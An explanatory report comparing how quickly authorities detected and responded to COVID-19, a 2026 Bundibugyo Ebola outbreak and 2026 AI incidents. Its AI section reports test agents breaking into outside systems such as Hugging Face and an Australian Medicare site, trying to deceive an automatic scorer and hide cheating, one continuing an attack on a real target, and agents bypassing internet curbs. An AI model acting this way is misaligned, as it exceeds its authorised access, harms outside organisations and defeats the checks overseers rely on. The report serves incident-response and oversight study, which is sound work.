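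A Chinese-led team published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. This let laboratories abroad design tests and developers start on vaccines, but a genome doesn't show how easily a virus spreads. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that people were infecting one another. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China.

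China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January, three days after the confirmation. Italy imposed a national lockdown on 9 March and the United Kingdom on 23 March. If characterization ended on 20 January, it took 21 days, and the decision phase took three days in Wuhan and 63 in the United Kingdom.

The vaccine had a separate calendar.

| Date | Step | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the genome | 0 |
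| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech begin large efficacy trials | 198 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December 2020 | Britain begins vaccinating the public | 332 |
| 24 February 2021 | Ghana receives the first shipment from COVAX, a scheme to share vaccines between countries | 410 |

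Implementation took much longer in some places than in others. By the end of 2021, more than a year after the first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

### Was February 2020 a lost month?

The Independent Panel called February 2020 a "lost month". WHO had already declared an emergency, its highest alarm at the time, and evidence from China was public, yet most governments chose to wait and see. The Panel also thought WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January, eight days earlier than it did. But governments reacted slowly to the actual declaration, which suggests that many wouldn't have used the extra days.

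The best evidence for the Panel's view is that some governments did act on the same information. Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, and South Korea approved a test in early February. But both had recently faced outbreaks of related viruses, so they had plans and laboratories that others lacked.

The opposing view is that earlier detection or better data would have mattered more. *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai et al., 2020) estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its controls one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had imposed them three weeks earlier. This suggests that extra time would have helped most in China, before other countries had anything to decide. However, three weeks before Wuhan was closed was 2 January, only three days after hospitals received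 the first notices. To act then, officials would have had to seal off a city of eleven million people on evidence from a few dozen patients, unless someone had detected the virus earlier.

Poor data also slowed countries that were ready to act. The first test kits from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave unreliable results, so few American laboratories could test for the virus for most of February. In mid-March, British officials said the country was about four weeks behind Italy, when the gap was probably closer to two. Part of the lost month should therefore be counted as characterization time. But the shortage of data was partly a result of governments' own slow decisions, since they could have paid for more testing in early February. The Panel is right that governments had time to act, even if they needed part of it to find out how far the virus had spread.

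### How the Ebola outbreak came to light

Several viruses cause Ebola disease. Zaire ebolavirus was the most common in past outbreaks, but the 2026 outbreak is due to Bundibugyo virus, which scientists first identified in Uganda in 2007. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reconstructs the early dates from official reports. The earliest documented patient, a health worker in the north-eastern province of Ituri, fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May a social media post drew attention to unexplained deaths in the mining area of Mongbwalu, and on 8 May the alert became official at the provincial level.

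WHO received an alert on 5 May that included the deaths of four health workers within four days, according to its *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). On 14 May, the national laboratory in Kinshasa found an ebolavirus other than Zaire in eight of 13 blood samples. The next day, it identified the species and the government declared an outbreak. Uganda also confirmed a case on 15 May by testing a stored sample from a Congolese man who had sought care in Kampala four days earlier.

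WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, by which time officials had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) acknowledges "significant uncertainties" about how many people were infected and how far the virus had spread. The Director-General declared the emergency without waiting for the emergency committee, which WHO (2026) notes no Director-General had done before. In January 2020, WHO had waited a week after its divided committee met before declaring an emergency over COVID-19.

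The virus had been spreading for much longer than these dates suggest. In August, WHO's regional director for Africa said that genetic sequencing put the start of the outbreak in February, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid.

A CDC model gives a similar date for the first infection. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) started each simulated outbreak with one person infected by an animal. The true number of deaths was unknown, so they assumed totals of 50, 100 and 200. For each total, they kept 500 simulations in which the first death came by 24 April and deaths reached that total by 24 May. The median date of the first infection was 19 February with 50 deaths, 8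 February with 100 and 29 January with 200. With 50 deaths, the middle half of the simulations ranged from 1 February to 8 March.

### A test for the wrong virus

The provincial laboratory in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, used a cartridge test that detects only Zaire ebolavirus. The first 20 samples all tested negative. According to paNOW, the health ministry's Ebola manager said local authorities then assumed the disease was not Ebola. Only laboratories in Kinshasa and Goma could test for Bundibugyo virus, and a rebel group held Goma.

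The samples therefore had to travel about 3,000 kilometres to Kinshasa. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) reports that sequencing there identified the virus within 16 hours. Most of the nine days between the alert and the first positive result were spent investigating the deaths, trying other tests and getting samples to a laboratory that could identify the virus.

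The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which monitors progress on the 100 Days Mission, claims in *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak* that a test for several Ebola species would have caught the outbreak "from the first sample". That may be true, but such a test could have saved at most nine days after the alert. It would have shortened the months-long delay before the alert only if somebody had taken samples during that time. Akande and colleagues cite regional reports that some patients in earlier clusters tested negative on routine tests. If those patients had Bundibugyo virus, a better test could have saved several weeks.

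The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) put more of the blame on clinicians. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) quotes its finding of a "critically low initial index of clinical suspicion". The two explanations reinforce each other, because a doctor who does suspect Ebola has less reason to keep investigating after a negative result. Detection required both a test broad enough to work and clinicians who would use it.

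Akande and colleagues want tests that cover whole families of viruses, or all the likely causes of a set of symptoms, and that clinics would also use between epidemics. They don't recommend a separate cartridge for Bundibugyo virus, because the same problem would return with the next unexpected species. They found that none of the 94 products in one database of vaccines, drugs and tests for Ebola and related viruses was specific to Bundibugyo. Zaire ebolavirus had caused larger epidemics and so created more demand.

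Officials knew which virus it was by mid-May, but testing remained slow after the declaration, and they often could not tell quickly which patients had it. On 27 May the Ituri laboratory analysed only three of the 73 samples it received that day, and 126 of the 774 samples collected in the country by then were still waiting to be analysed. WHO listed the first test for emergency use on 2 July, 48 days after the declaration.

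### Responding without an approved vaccine

An approved vaccine, Ervebo, protects against Zaire ebolavirus. Laboratory and animal tests suggest it may also give some protection against Bundibugyo virus, but nobody knows whether it does so in people. According to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola at 100 days*, the first shipment of Ervebo reached Kinshasa on 21 August, 98 days after the declaration. In October, Congolese researchers began testing the vaccine in a trial called Tumaini.

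The researchers offer Ervebo to contacts of confirmed patients up to 21 days after exposure. Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* reports that they want to know whether the vaccine reduces severe illness and death, even if it doesn't prevent infection.

On 30 November, 199 days after the declaration, Tumaini's staff gave the first doses of a vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus by the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India. For COVID-19, Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech began their large efficacy trials 198 days after the genome appeared. Developers thus took about as long to reach this stage with a virus known for 19 years as with a new one. However, the COVID-19 trials enrolled tens of thousands of people each, while the new part of Tumaini starts with 200, and fighting in Ituri makes any trial harder to run.

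As of the start of December 2026, there is no approved vaccine against Bundibugyo virus. VIDAL's *Ebola* reports that a WHO official hopes for the first efficacy results on the Oxford vaccine in January 2027. allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026) says that doses of a second Bundibugyo-specific vaccine, from Moderna, are already in Congo and should enter the trial soon. Researchers began testing two drug treatments on patients within six weeks of the declaration, whereas the first trials in the West African epidemic of 2014–2016 took more than a year to start. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) describes a separate trial of a pill for people who have just been exposed.

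This has become the second largest Ebola outbreak on record. The last column of the table shows the average weekly increase since the previous row.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Confirmed deaths | New cases per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 8 | 4 | – |
| 27 May | 125 | 17 | About 70 |
| 11 August | 4,450 | 2,063 | About 400 |
| 22 August | 5,514 | 2,642 | About 680 |
| 5 October | 8,665 | 4,178 | About 500 |
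| 30 November | 12,366 | 6,082 | About 460 |

Nhân Dân's *Vaccine chống virus Ebola chủng Bundibugyo đầu tiên bước vào giai đoạn* reports the latest count from Congo's health authorities. The August figures are from The Standard (2026) and ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), and the October figures are from Akande and colleagues. Weekly confirmed cases have fallen since August, so the outbreak as a whole is no longer doubling, but the number of confirmed cases depends on how many patients the health teams reach and test.

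A vaccine would have given those teams another way to protect contacts and themselves, but its absence doesn't fully explain the epidemic. Uganda faced the same virus without an approved vaccine and ended its outbreak after 20 confirmed cases, though it had far fewer infections at the start and no war in the affected area. Responders in Congo have also brought several of the outbreak's first centres under control, including Mongbwalu, by isolating patients, tracing contacts and burying the dead safely.

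These measures take longer where teams can't work. WHO has counted at least 94 attacks on health care in Congo since the emergency began (Libnanews, *Ebola*, 2026). In August, health authorities said that 60% to 70% of new patients had not been on any list of contacts. The UN and Africa CDC said in a joint statement that two thirds of confirmed deaths occur outside treatment centres (allAfrica, *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak*, 2026). Many of these people could have infected their families before anyone isolated them. Vaccinating contacts would also be difficult, because teams have to find them first.

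### The two epidemics on one timeline

The table gives the estimated date of first infection and the date each phase ended, with the vaccine marking the end of implementation. *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2* (Pekar, Magee and colleagues, 2022) dates the first human COVID-19 infection to around 18 November 2019, with a range from 23 October to 8 December.

| | COVID-19 | Bundibugyo Ebola |
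|---|---|---|
| Estimated first infection | About 18 November 2019 | About 19 February 2026 |
| First recognised signal | 30 December 2019 (42 days later) | 5 May 2026 (75 days later) |
| Adequate assessment | 20 January 2020 (21 days later) | 15 May 2026 (10 days later) |
| Authorised response: WHO emergency | 30 January 2020 (10 days later) | 17 May 2026 (2 days later) |
| Authorised response: national measures | 23 March 2020 in Britain (63 days after the assessment) | 15 May 2026 in Congo (same day) |
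| First vaccine authorised against the virus | 2 December 2020 | None by 1 December 2026 |

Congo and WHO declared an emergency faster than most governments acted against COVID-19, but their decision was also easier. An Ebola declaration starts a familiar routine in a country facing its seventeenth outbreak, while a lockdown closes most of the economy.

The decision phase also continues after a declaration until the response has money. By 20 May, WHO had released $3.9 million from its emergency fund. Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026) puts the cost of the response from November 2026 to May 2027 at $1.576 billion. By August, some health workers had gone on strike over unpaid wages, and according to the joint statement in November, late pay was still slowing the response. The Independent Panel, in *The World Must Take Urgent and Bold Action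 to Turn the Tide* (2026), called for faster action on financing, vaccines, tests and public health measures. The two days in the table are therefore the time to a formal decision, and full funding took much longer.

### What acting earlier would have saved

In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) fitted a model to English data on deaths, hospital patients and tests, then simulated starting the first national lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March. Estimated first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400). That is 23,000 fewer deaths, though the reduction could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000.

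The estimate assumes that the lockdown would have cut transmission just as much a week earlier, but people might have been less willing to stay at home when fewer were dying. The estimate also counts only the first wave. Some of the people an earlier lockdown saved could have caught the virus the following winter, before they were vaccinated.

Simon Wood (2022), a statistician, raises a different objection in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*. He worked back from the dates of death and found that fatal infections were probably already falling when the lockdown began. If so, much of the reduction in transmission came from voluntary changes and milder measures, and a lockdown a week earlier might have saved fewer lives than the model implies. Starting those milder measures earlier would still have saved lives.

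The model estimates the effect of acting a week earlier but doesn't identify which stage of the response could have been shortened. Ministers could have gained the seven days by deciding faster, or by having enough tests to see in early March how far the virus had spread.

Mooring and colleagues' Ebola scenarios show how much an early start matters, although the researchers give no comparable number of lives. They assumed that health workers would begin isolating patients on 24 May. With 70% of patients isolated, 6% of simulated outbreaks reached 10,000 cases by 22 August if 50 people had died by 24 May, compared with 42% if 200 had died. The researchers treat a higher starting death toll as roughly equivalent to intervening later, and the median date of first infection was three weeks earlier in the simulations with 200 deaths.

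These probabilities also depend on the assumptions that an average patient infects about 2.5 others before the response begins and that isolated patients infect nobody. The model leaves out people's own efforts to avoid the sick. Congo had confirmed 2,642 deaths by 22 August, more than in at least 90% of the simulations that started from 50 deaths with 70% isolation. Either the outbreak was larger in May than in those simulations, or health workers isolated fewer patients, or both.

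### Start dates that nobody knew at the time

In the table, Ebola detection took 75 days, but the figure depends on when the count starts.

| Possible start | Evidence | When the evidence was published | Days until the alert of 5 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January to 19 February | Medians from the CDC model | 5 June | 75–96 |
| February | Genetic sequencing | 10 August | 66–93 |
| 30 March | Red Cross report of a series of deaths in Mongbwalu | 16 May | 36 |
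| 24 April | First documented patient | May | 11 |

The 7-1-7 target calls for detection within a week. The alert came four days late counting from the last date, and more than two months late counting from the first. Investigators may still change these dates. They are examining a February funeral in Mongbwalu at which relatives handled the body, but have not established that it started the outbreak. A date from sequencing is an estimate and can also change as laboratories obtain more samples from early patients.

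Onset can come later than the first infection. There may have been a few patients with fever in February, but malaria is common in the region and the local test could not detect their virus, so health workers could not reasonably have been expected to identify them. By 30 March, according to the Red Cross, deaths had caused widespread fear in Mongbwalu. If those deaths were due to Ebola, which isn't certain, onset was around then, and the health system took about five weeks to detect what residents had already noticed.

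The February date is still useful for deciding what to buy. If local clinics had had a test for several Ebola species, onset would have come earlier, because testing a single patient could have revealed the outbreak. The later date is better for judging how people performed with the tools they had.

Later evidence can change which patient is considered the first. The joint WHO–China study in 2021 dated the earliest COVID-19 case to 8 December 2019. Later that year the biologist Michael Worobey argued from interviews and hospital records that this patient had fallen ill on 16 December, and that the earliest known case was a market trader who became sick around 10 December. The Panel's criticism of February 2020 doesn't depend on these dates, because it concerns a warning that WHO had already made public.

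Hindsight also makes the early signals look clearer than they were. In late 2024 another remote part of Congo reported an unexplained illness with many deaths, and people abroad speculated about a new virus. Investigators attributed it mostly to malaria and common respiratory infections in malnourished people. An official who read about the deaths in Mongbwalu on 5 May 2026 had reason to think of that episode as well as Ebola. A fair estimate of how much sooner officials could have acted must include the clusters of deaths that turned out to have ordinary causes, which chronologies of famous epidemics leave out.

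## AI incidents and the time to respond to them

In both epidemics, the virus spread for weeks before doctors recognised it. Several AI incidents in 2026 also went unnoticed for weeks, although the evidence was in the developers' logs. In these incidents, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' computer systems, which neither company had intended. None was a catastrophe, and the worst damage the companies have reported is the theft of data and login credentials.

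The incidents provide a dated record of how fast people respond when an AI system does something harmful. The *incident clock* is the time from the harmful act until someone has stopped it and dealt with the damage, which takes hours to months. The *capability clock* is the time from when AI systems begin to acquire a dangerous ability until developers and governments have safeguards against it, which takes months to years. A company could stop every misbehaving agent within a day and still lack adequate safeguards for its next model.

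### Three sets of intrusions

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. In July, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests.

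Most of the dates below come from the companies' own reports: OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). For the Medicare case, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

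| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics website | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time | April for the earliest |
| Victim notices | Between 11 and 15 July | Only after OpenAI's email | Only after Anthropic's notice (two of three; the third not yet reached by 30 July) |
| Developer notices | 19 July | By 12 August | 23 July |
| Developer links its agents to the victim | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
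| Developer notifies the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public learns of the intrusion | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | 24 September | 30 July |
| Early corrective step | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 19 July | Government closes the website, by 24 September | Anthropic stops all cyber evaluations, 23 July |
| Intrusion to link | 9 days | At most 54 days | 12–16 weeks for the earliest |
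| Link to notification | Less than a day | At least 29 days | 3 days |

Published dates for the Medicare intrusion conflict. It took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian east coast time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. That explains the earlier date in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, which is probably a mistake for June.

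Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on Monday 13 July, Hugging Face detected it on Saturday 11 July. The two accounts could both be right if an automatic warning appeared at the weekend and staff acted on it on Monday. Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

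Hugging Face would have had to complete detection, characterization, decision and implementation in less than two days to prevent the worst of the theft. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained internal data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and were downloading private source code about 44 hours later.

AI also sped up characterization. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, work that it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and it advises others to have one ready before an emergency.

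### Signals before the July breach

The nine days between the breach and OpenAI's discovery of its own role leave out several earlier signals. OpenAI's report describes three.

| Date | Signal | OpenAI's response | Days before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the internet without permission | None described | 46 |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a cybersecurity test in which agents are exchanging messages | Advise that stopping the test is not required | 14 |
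| 5 July | Responders find that agents have compromised an internal system | Take the system offline, rebuild it and resume tests on 7 July | 6 |

Stopping the tests would have been quick. Responders began shutting down the active runs five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. If they had done the same on 27 June, and kept the tests off until they understood the problem, they would have had almost two weeks to spare.

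The signal on 27 June reached people who could have acted on it, so detection worked at that point. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the communication between agents. The delay after the alert was mainly in characterization, as with the radar contact before Pearl Harbor. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Judging the responders fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

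The response on 5 July was fast but inadequate. Agents were back on the public internet within 47 hours of the rebuilt system coming online.

Even after the breach, OpenAI needed outside help to recognise its part in it. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned new activity inside OpenAI. Staff made the connection on 20 July, when the two companies compared findings and saw that both were looking at the same stolen credentials.

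OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from a US security think tank, says the evidence suggests OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face went public. The later technical report supports part of each account, since OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert but linking it to the attack depended on Hugging Face's records.

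Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period 7–13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so their review doesn't cover the signals in May and June or how OpenAI discovered its role in the attack.

### Incidents found by looking back

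Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified all three of its cases by the second day. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI widened its search to "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the Medicare intrusion. The evidence in these cases had existed for weeks or months, and the main cause of delay was that nobody had looked for it.

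These discoveries followed from one victim, Hugging Face, noticing an attack. If it had missed the attack, the other intrusions might have stayed hidden for much longer. As with outbreaks, the record omits incidents that nobody has found. CNAS cites Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who thinks companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents inside their own systems. The known delays may therefore be unrepresentative.

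In the Medicare case, telling the victim also took a long time. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August but did not send its email until 10 September, to an address where members of the public report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, saw it about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email was sent. Ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September.

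OpenAI took up to 54 of the 95 days between the intrusion and that briefing to record the intrusion, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in the government. Officials spent the last 12 days working out what had happened. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

Slow notification also happens outside AI companies. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency had known about 71% of them for at least 50 days before reporting them. The comparison is loose, because most of the agency's recent breaches involved criminals who tricked customers into giving up their details, but by that standard 29 days is not unusual.

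New laws set much shorter limits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists several of them. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice allows two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

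These limits generally start when the developer learns of an incident. A five-day limit would have brought OpenAI's notification forward from 10 September to 17 August at the latest, but it would not have shortened the time before OpenAI found the intrusion. The limit also might not have applied, because the website held no personal records and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

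### How fast capabilities outgrow their safeguards

Developers track dangerous AI capabilities mainly with thresholds. Under a frontier safety policy, a company tests its models for these capabilities and commits in advance to particular safeguards if a model crosses a set level. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. A "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could create new ones.

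OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, in *Path to Astra*. These are the dates OpenAI applied the labels, and its models may have acquired the abilities at other times. The February label was a precaution, and OpenAI had already said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

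Legislation can take longer. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both of OpenAI's designations fall within that gap of about a year, which doesn't include the time legislators spent on the bill.

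But California's similar law, SB 53, took effect about three months after the governor signed it in September 2025. A law like this can also keep up with changes in technology because it requires companies to set thresholds and follow their own rules, so legislators don't have to pass a new law each time a model crosses one. Its effectiveness then depends on whether the company chose good thresholds and tests.

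The EU code also tries to gain time by requiring developers to estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest risk level, so that authorities can prepare before it exists. This estimate is the capability clock's closest equivalent to an asteroid's impact date, but it is much less reliable.

### When tests reach their ceiling

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it could describe an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as reaching "at least" 16 hours.

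That result is good enough if a safeguard applies from eight hours, but if it applies from 40, nobody can tell whether the model has crossed the threshold, and characterization has to wait for harder tests. METR would need longer tasks and people to attempt them for comparison. Suppose this work takes eight months and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, roughly the pace Anthropic gives in *When AI builds itself* (2026). If a model could complete 16-hour tasks when the work began, its successors could complete 64-hour tasks by the time the new tests were ready.

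Cheating makes the results harder to interpret. CNAS reports METR's finding that at least one in six successes by leading models on its hardest tasks involved cheating. If a model appears to solve 60% of the tasks but a sixth of those successes involved cheating, it really solved 50%.

People outside the companies also start late. CNAS estimates that in early 2026 the models companies used internally were two months ahead of those the public could use, which is a large part of a seven-month interval. The US government's main technical office for advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $10 million a year for such work, compared with about $88 million at Britain's AI Security Institute.

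### Proposals for each phase

Researchers had proposed ways to shorten the response before the 2026 intrusions became public. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an early paper on the problem by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), describes a hypothetical company that uses AI to speed up its own research until it loses control of the process. Some employees see the danger but don't know whom in government to contact. The paper's recommendations therefore concentrate on getting information out of companies early.

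The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for an emergency response. Zhang and colleagues (November 2025) want China to require frontier safety policies as part of its existing emergency system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) begins at a later stage, when an AI system is already outside human control.

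| Phase | Wasil and colleagues | Somani and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Interviews with developers' staff, expert hotlines, auditors inside companies | Shared definition and criteria, tracking of computing resources | Tests for dangerous abilities at set intervals | Out of scope |
| Characterization | Government unit to forecast capabilities | Standardised, more reliable tests | Thresholds set in advance | Out of scope |
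| Decision | Agreed triggers, clear duties for each agency | Escalation rules, mandatory reporting | Safeguards promised in advance for each threshold | Automatic or escalating measures, depending on the cause |
| Implementation | Written plans and regular drills | Fast, flexible containment | Safeguards applied to the model | Containment, then removal of the threat |

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from a system that deliberately works against human control. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. Against an adversarial system, authorities would escalate from isolating it to shutting down networks or even power supplies. They would have to remove the threat before lifting the restrictions, or it could return.

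In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a harmful software package on a public registry, and the registry's security systems removed it about an hour later. This automatic response was useful because nobody had to find out who had uploaded the package or why before it was removed. But it was still too slow to prevent 15 real systems from running the package.

Gruetzemacher argues that a response should work even when detection and verification are poor, but a circuit breaker still needs something to trigger it. It is useless if it never trips, and operators will be tempted to switch it off if it trips too often. His proposal shortens the decision phase but leaves much of the detection problem unsolved.

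Thresholds can be ambiguous too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests. The description of level 4 includes concealment, measurable harm and three or more signs in one case. The Hugging Face breach began in a controlled test, but the agents also tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer and harmed another company. Officials could defend either level 1 or level 4, so they would still have to argue about the classification during an emergency.

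### Which delay mattered most

CNAS argues that AI incidents can be detected late because companies may lack the monitoring to notice when their models do harm, and governments often learn of incidents only if companies choose to tell them. The Medicare and Anthropic cases fit this explanation well, since neither the developers nor the victims they contacted had noticed the intrusions at the time.

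The Hugging Face breach fits the four-stage split less well. OpenAI had alerts in June and early July, but its staff misjudged what they meant. Even after the breach, the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the test answers. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face also corrected its account, including the length of the attack.

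Anthropic argues that its cases were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. Its models had been given a false description of their surroundings and mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise, but one continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. The interpretation affects the remedy, because a company can fix a badly configured test in days, whereas changing how a model behaves may require new training. Gruetzemacher's choice between circuit breakers and escalation depends on a similar judgement.

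Others think the main problem is unwillingness to decide. CNAS points out that leading US companies are expected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and are racing to release models that justify the expense. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after discovering a serious compromise. Commercial pressure could explain this, but OpenAI's account suggests that its leaders hadn't understood the danger, and there is no public evidence that they had and chose to continue anyway.

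The failed repair of early July is part of the evidence for blaming an untested response. On 19 July, agents running on a different model also regained access to an OpenAI system, using material that earlier agents had left behind. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices. Players in RAND's simulated emergency shared this fear.

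For the July breach, the dates most strongly suggest that characterization took longest, because OpenAI had a signal 46 days ahead and could stop its tests within hours. Detection took longest in the Medicare case and, as far as the dates show, in Anthropic's. Neither result is much of a guide to a catastrophe, whose deadline nobody knows. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would leave time for investigation and debate. Gruetzemacher thinks some forms could develop faster than people can make decisions, in which case only measures authorised in advance would help.

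### The pauses of 2026

Developers have shown they can stop some of their own work quickly. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. On 25 July, six days after the alert, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack.

Broader pauses followed at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions a temporary halt in AI training at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training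 environments.

In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the trigger to 20 September, and OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September. Characterization, decision and the start of implementation took five days at most if that is the right trigger. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer, which would make the response much slower.

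These pauses are good evidence that a company can act within days when the decision is its own, but weak evidence of how quickly governments could order a pause or competitors could agree on one. The companies acted after their agents had already caused problems, and none of them had to give up its business for long. They also did not have to stop a system that was resisting them. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, and Anthropic found no model pursuing a goal of its own.

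Even a cooperative shutdown can be incomplete. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on any model in the research model's family was off. OpenAI later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.
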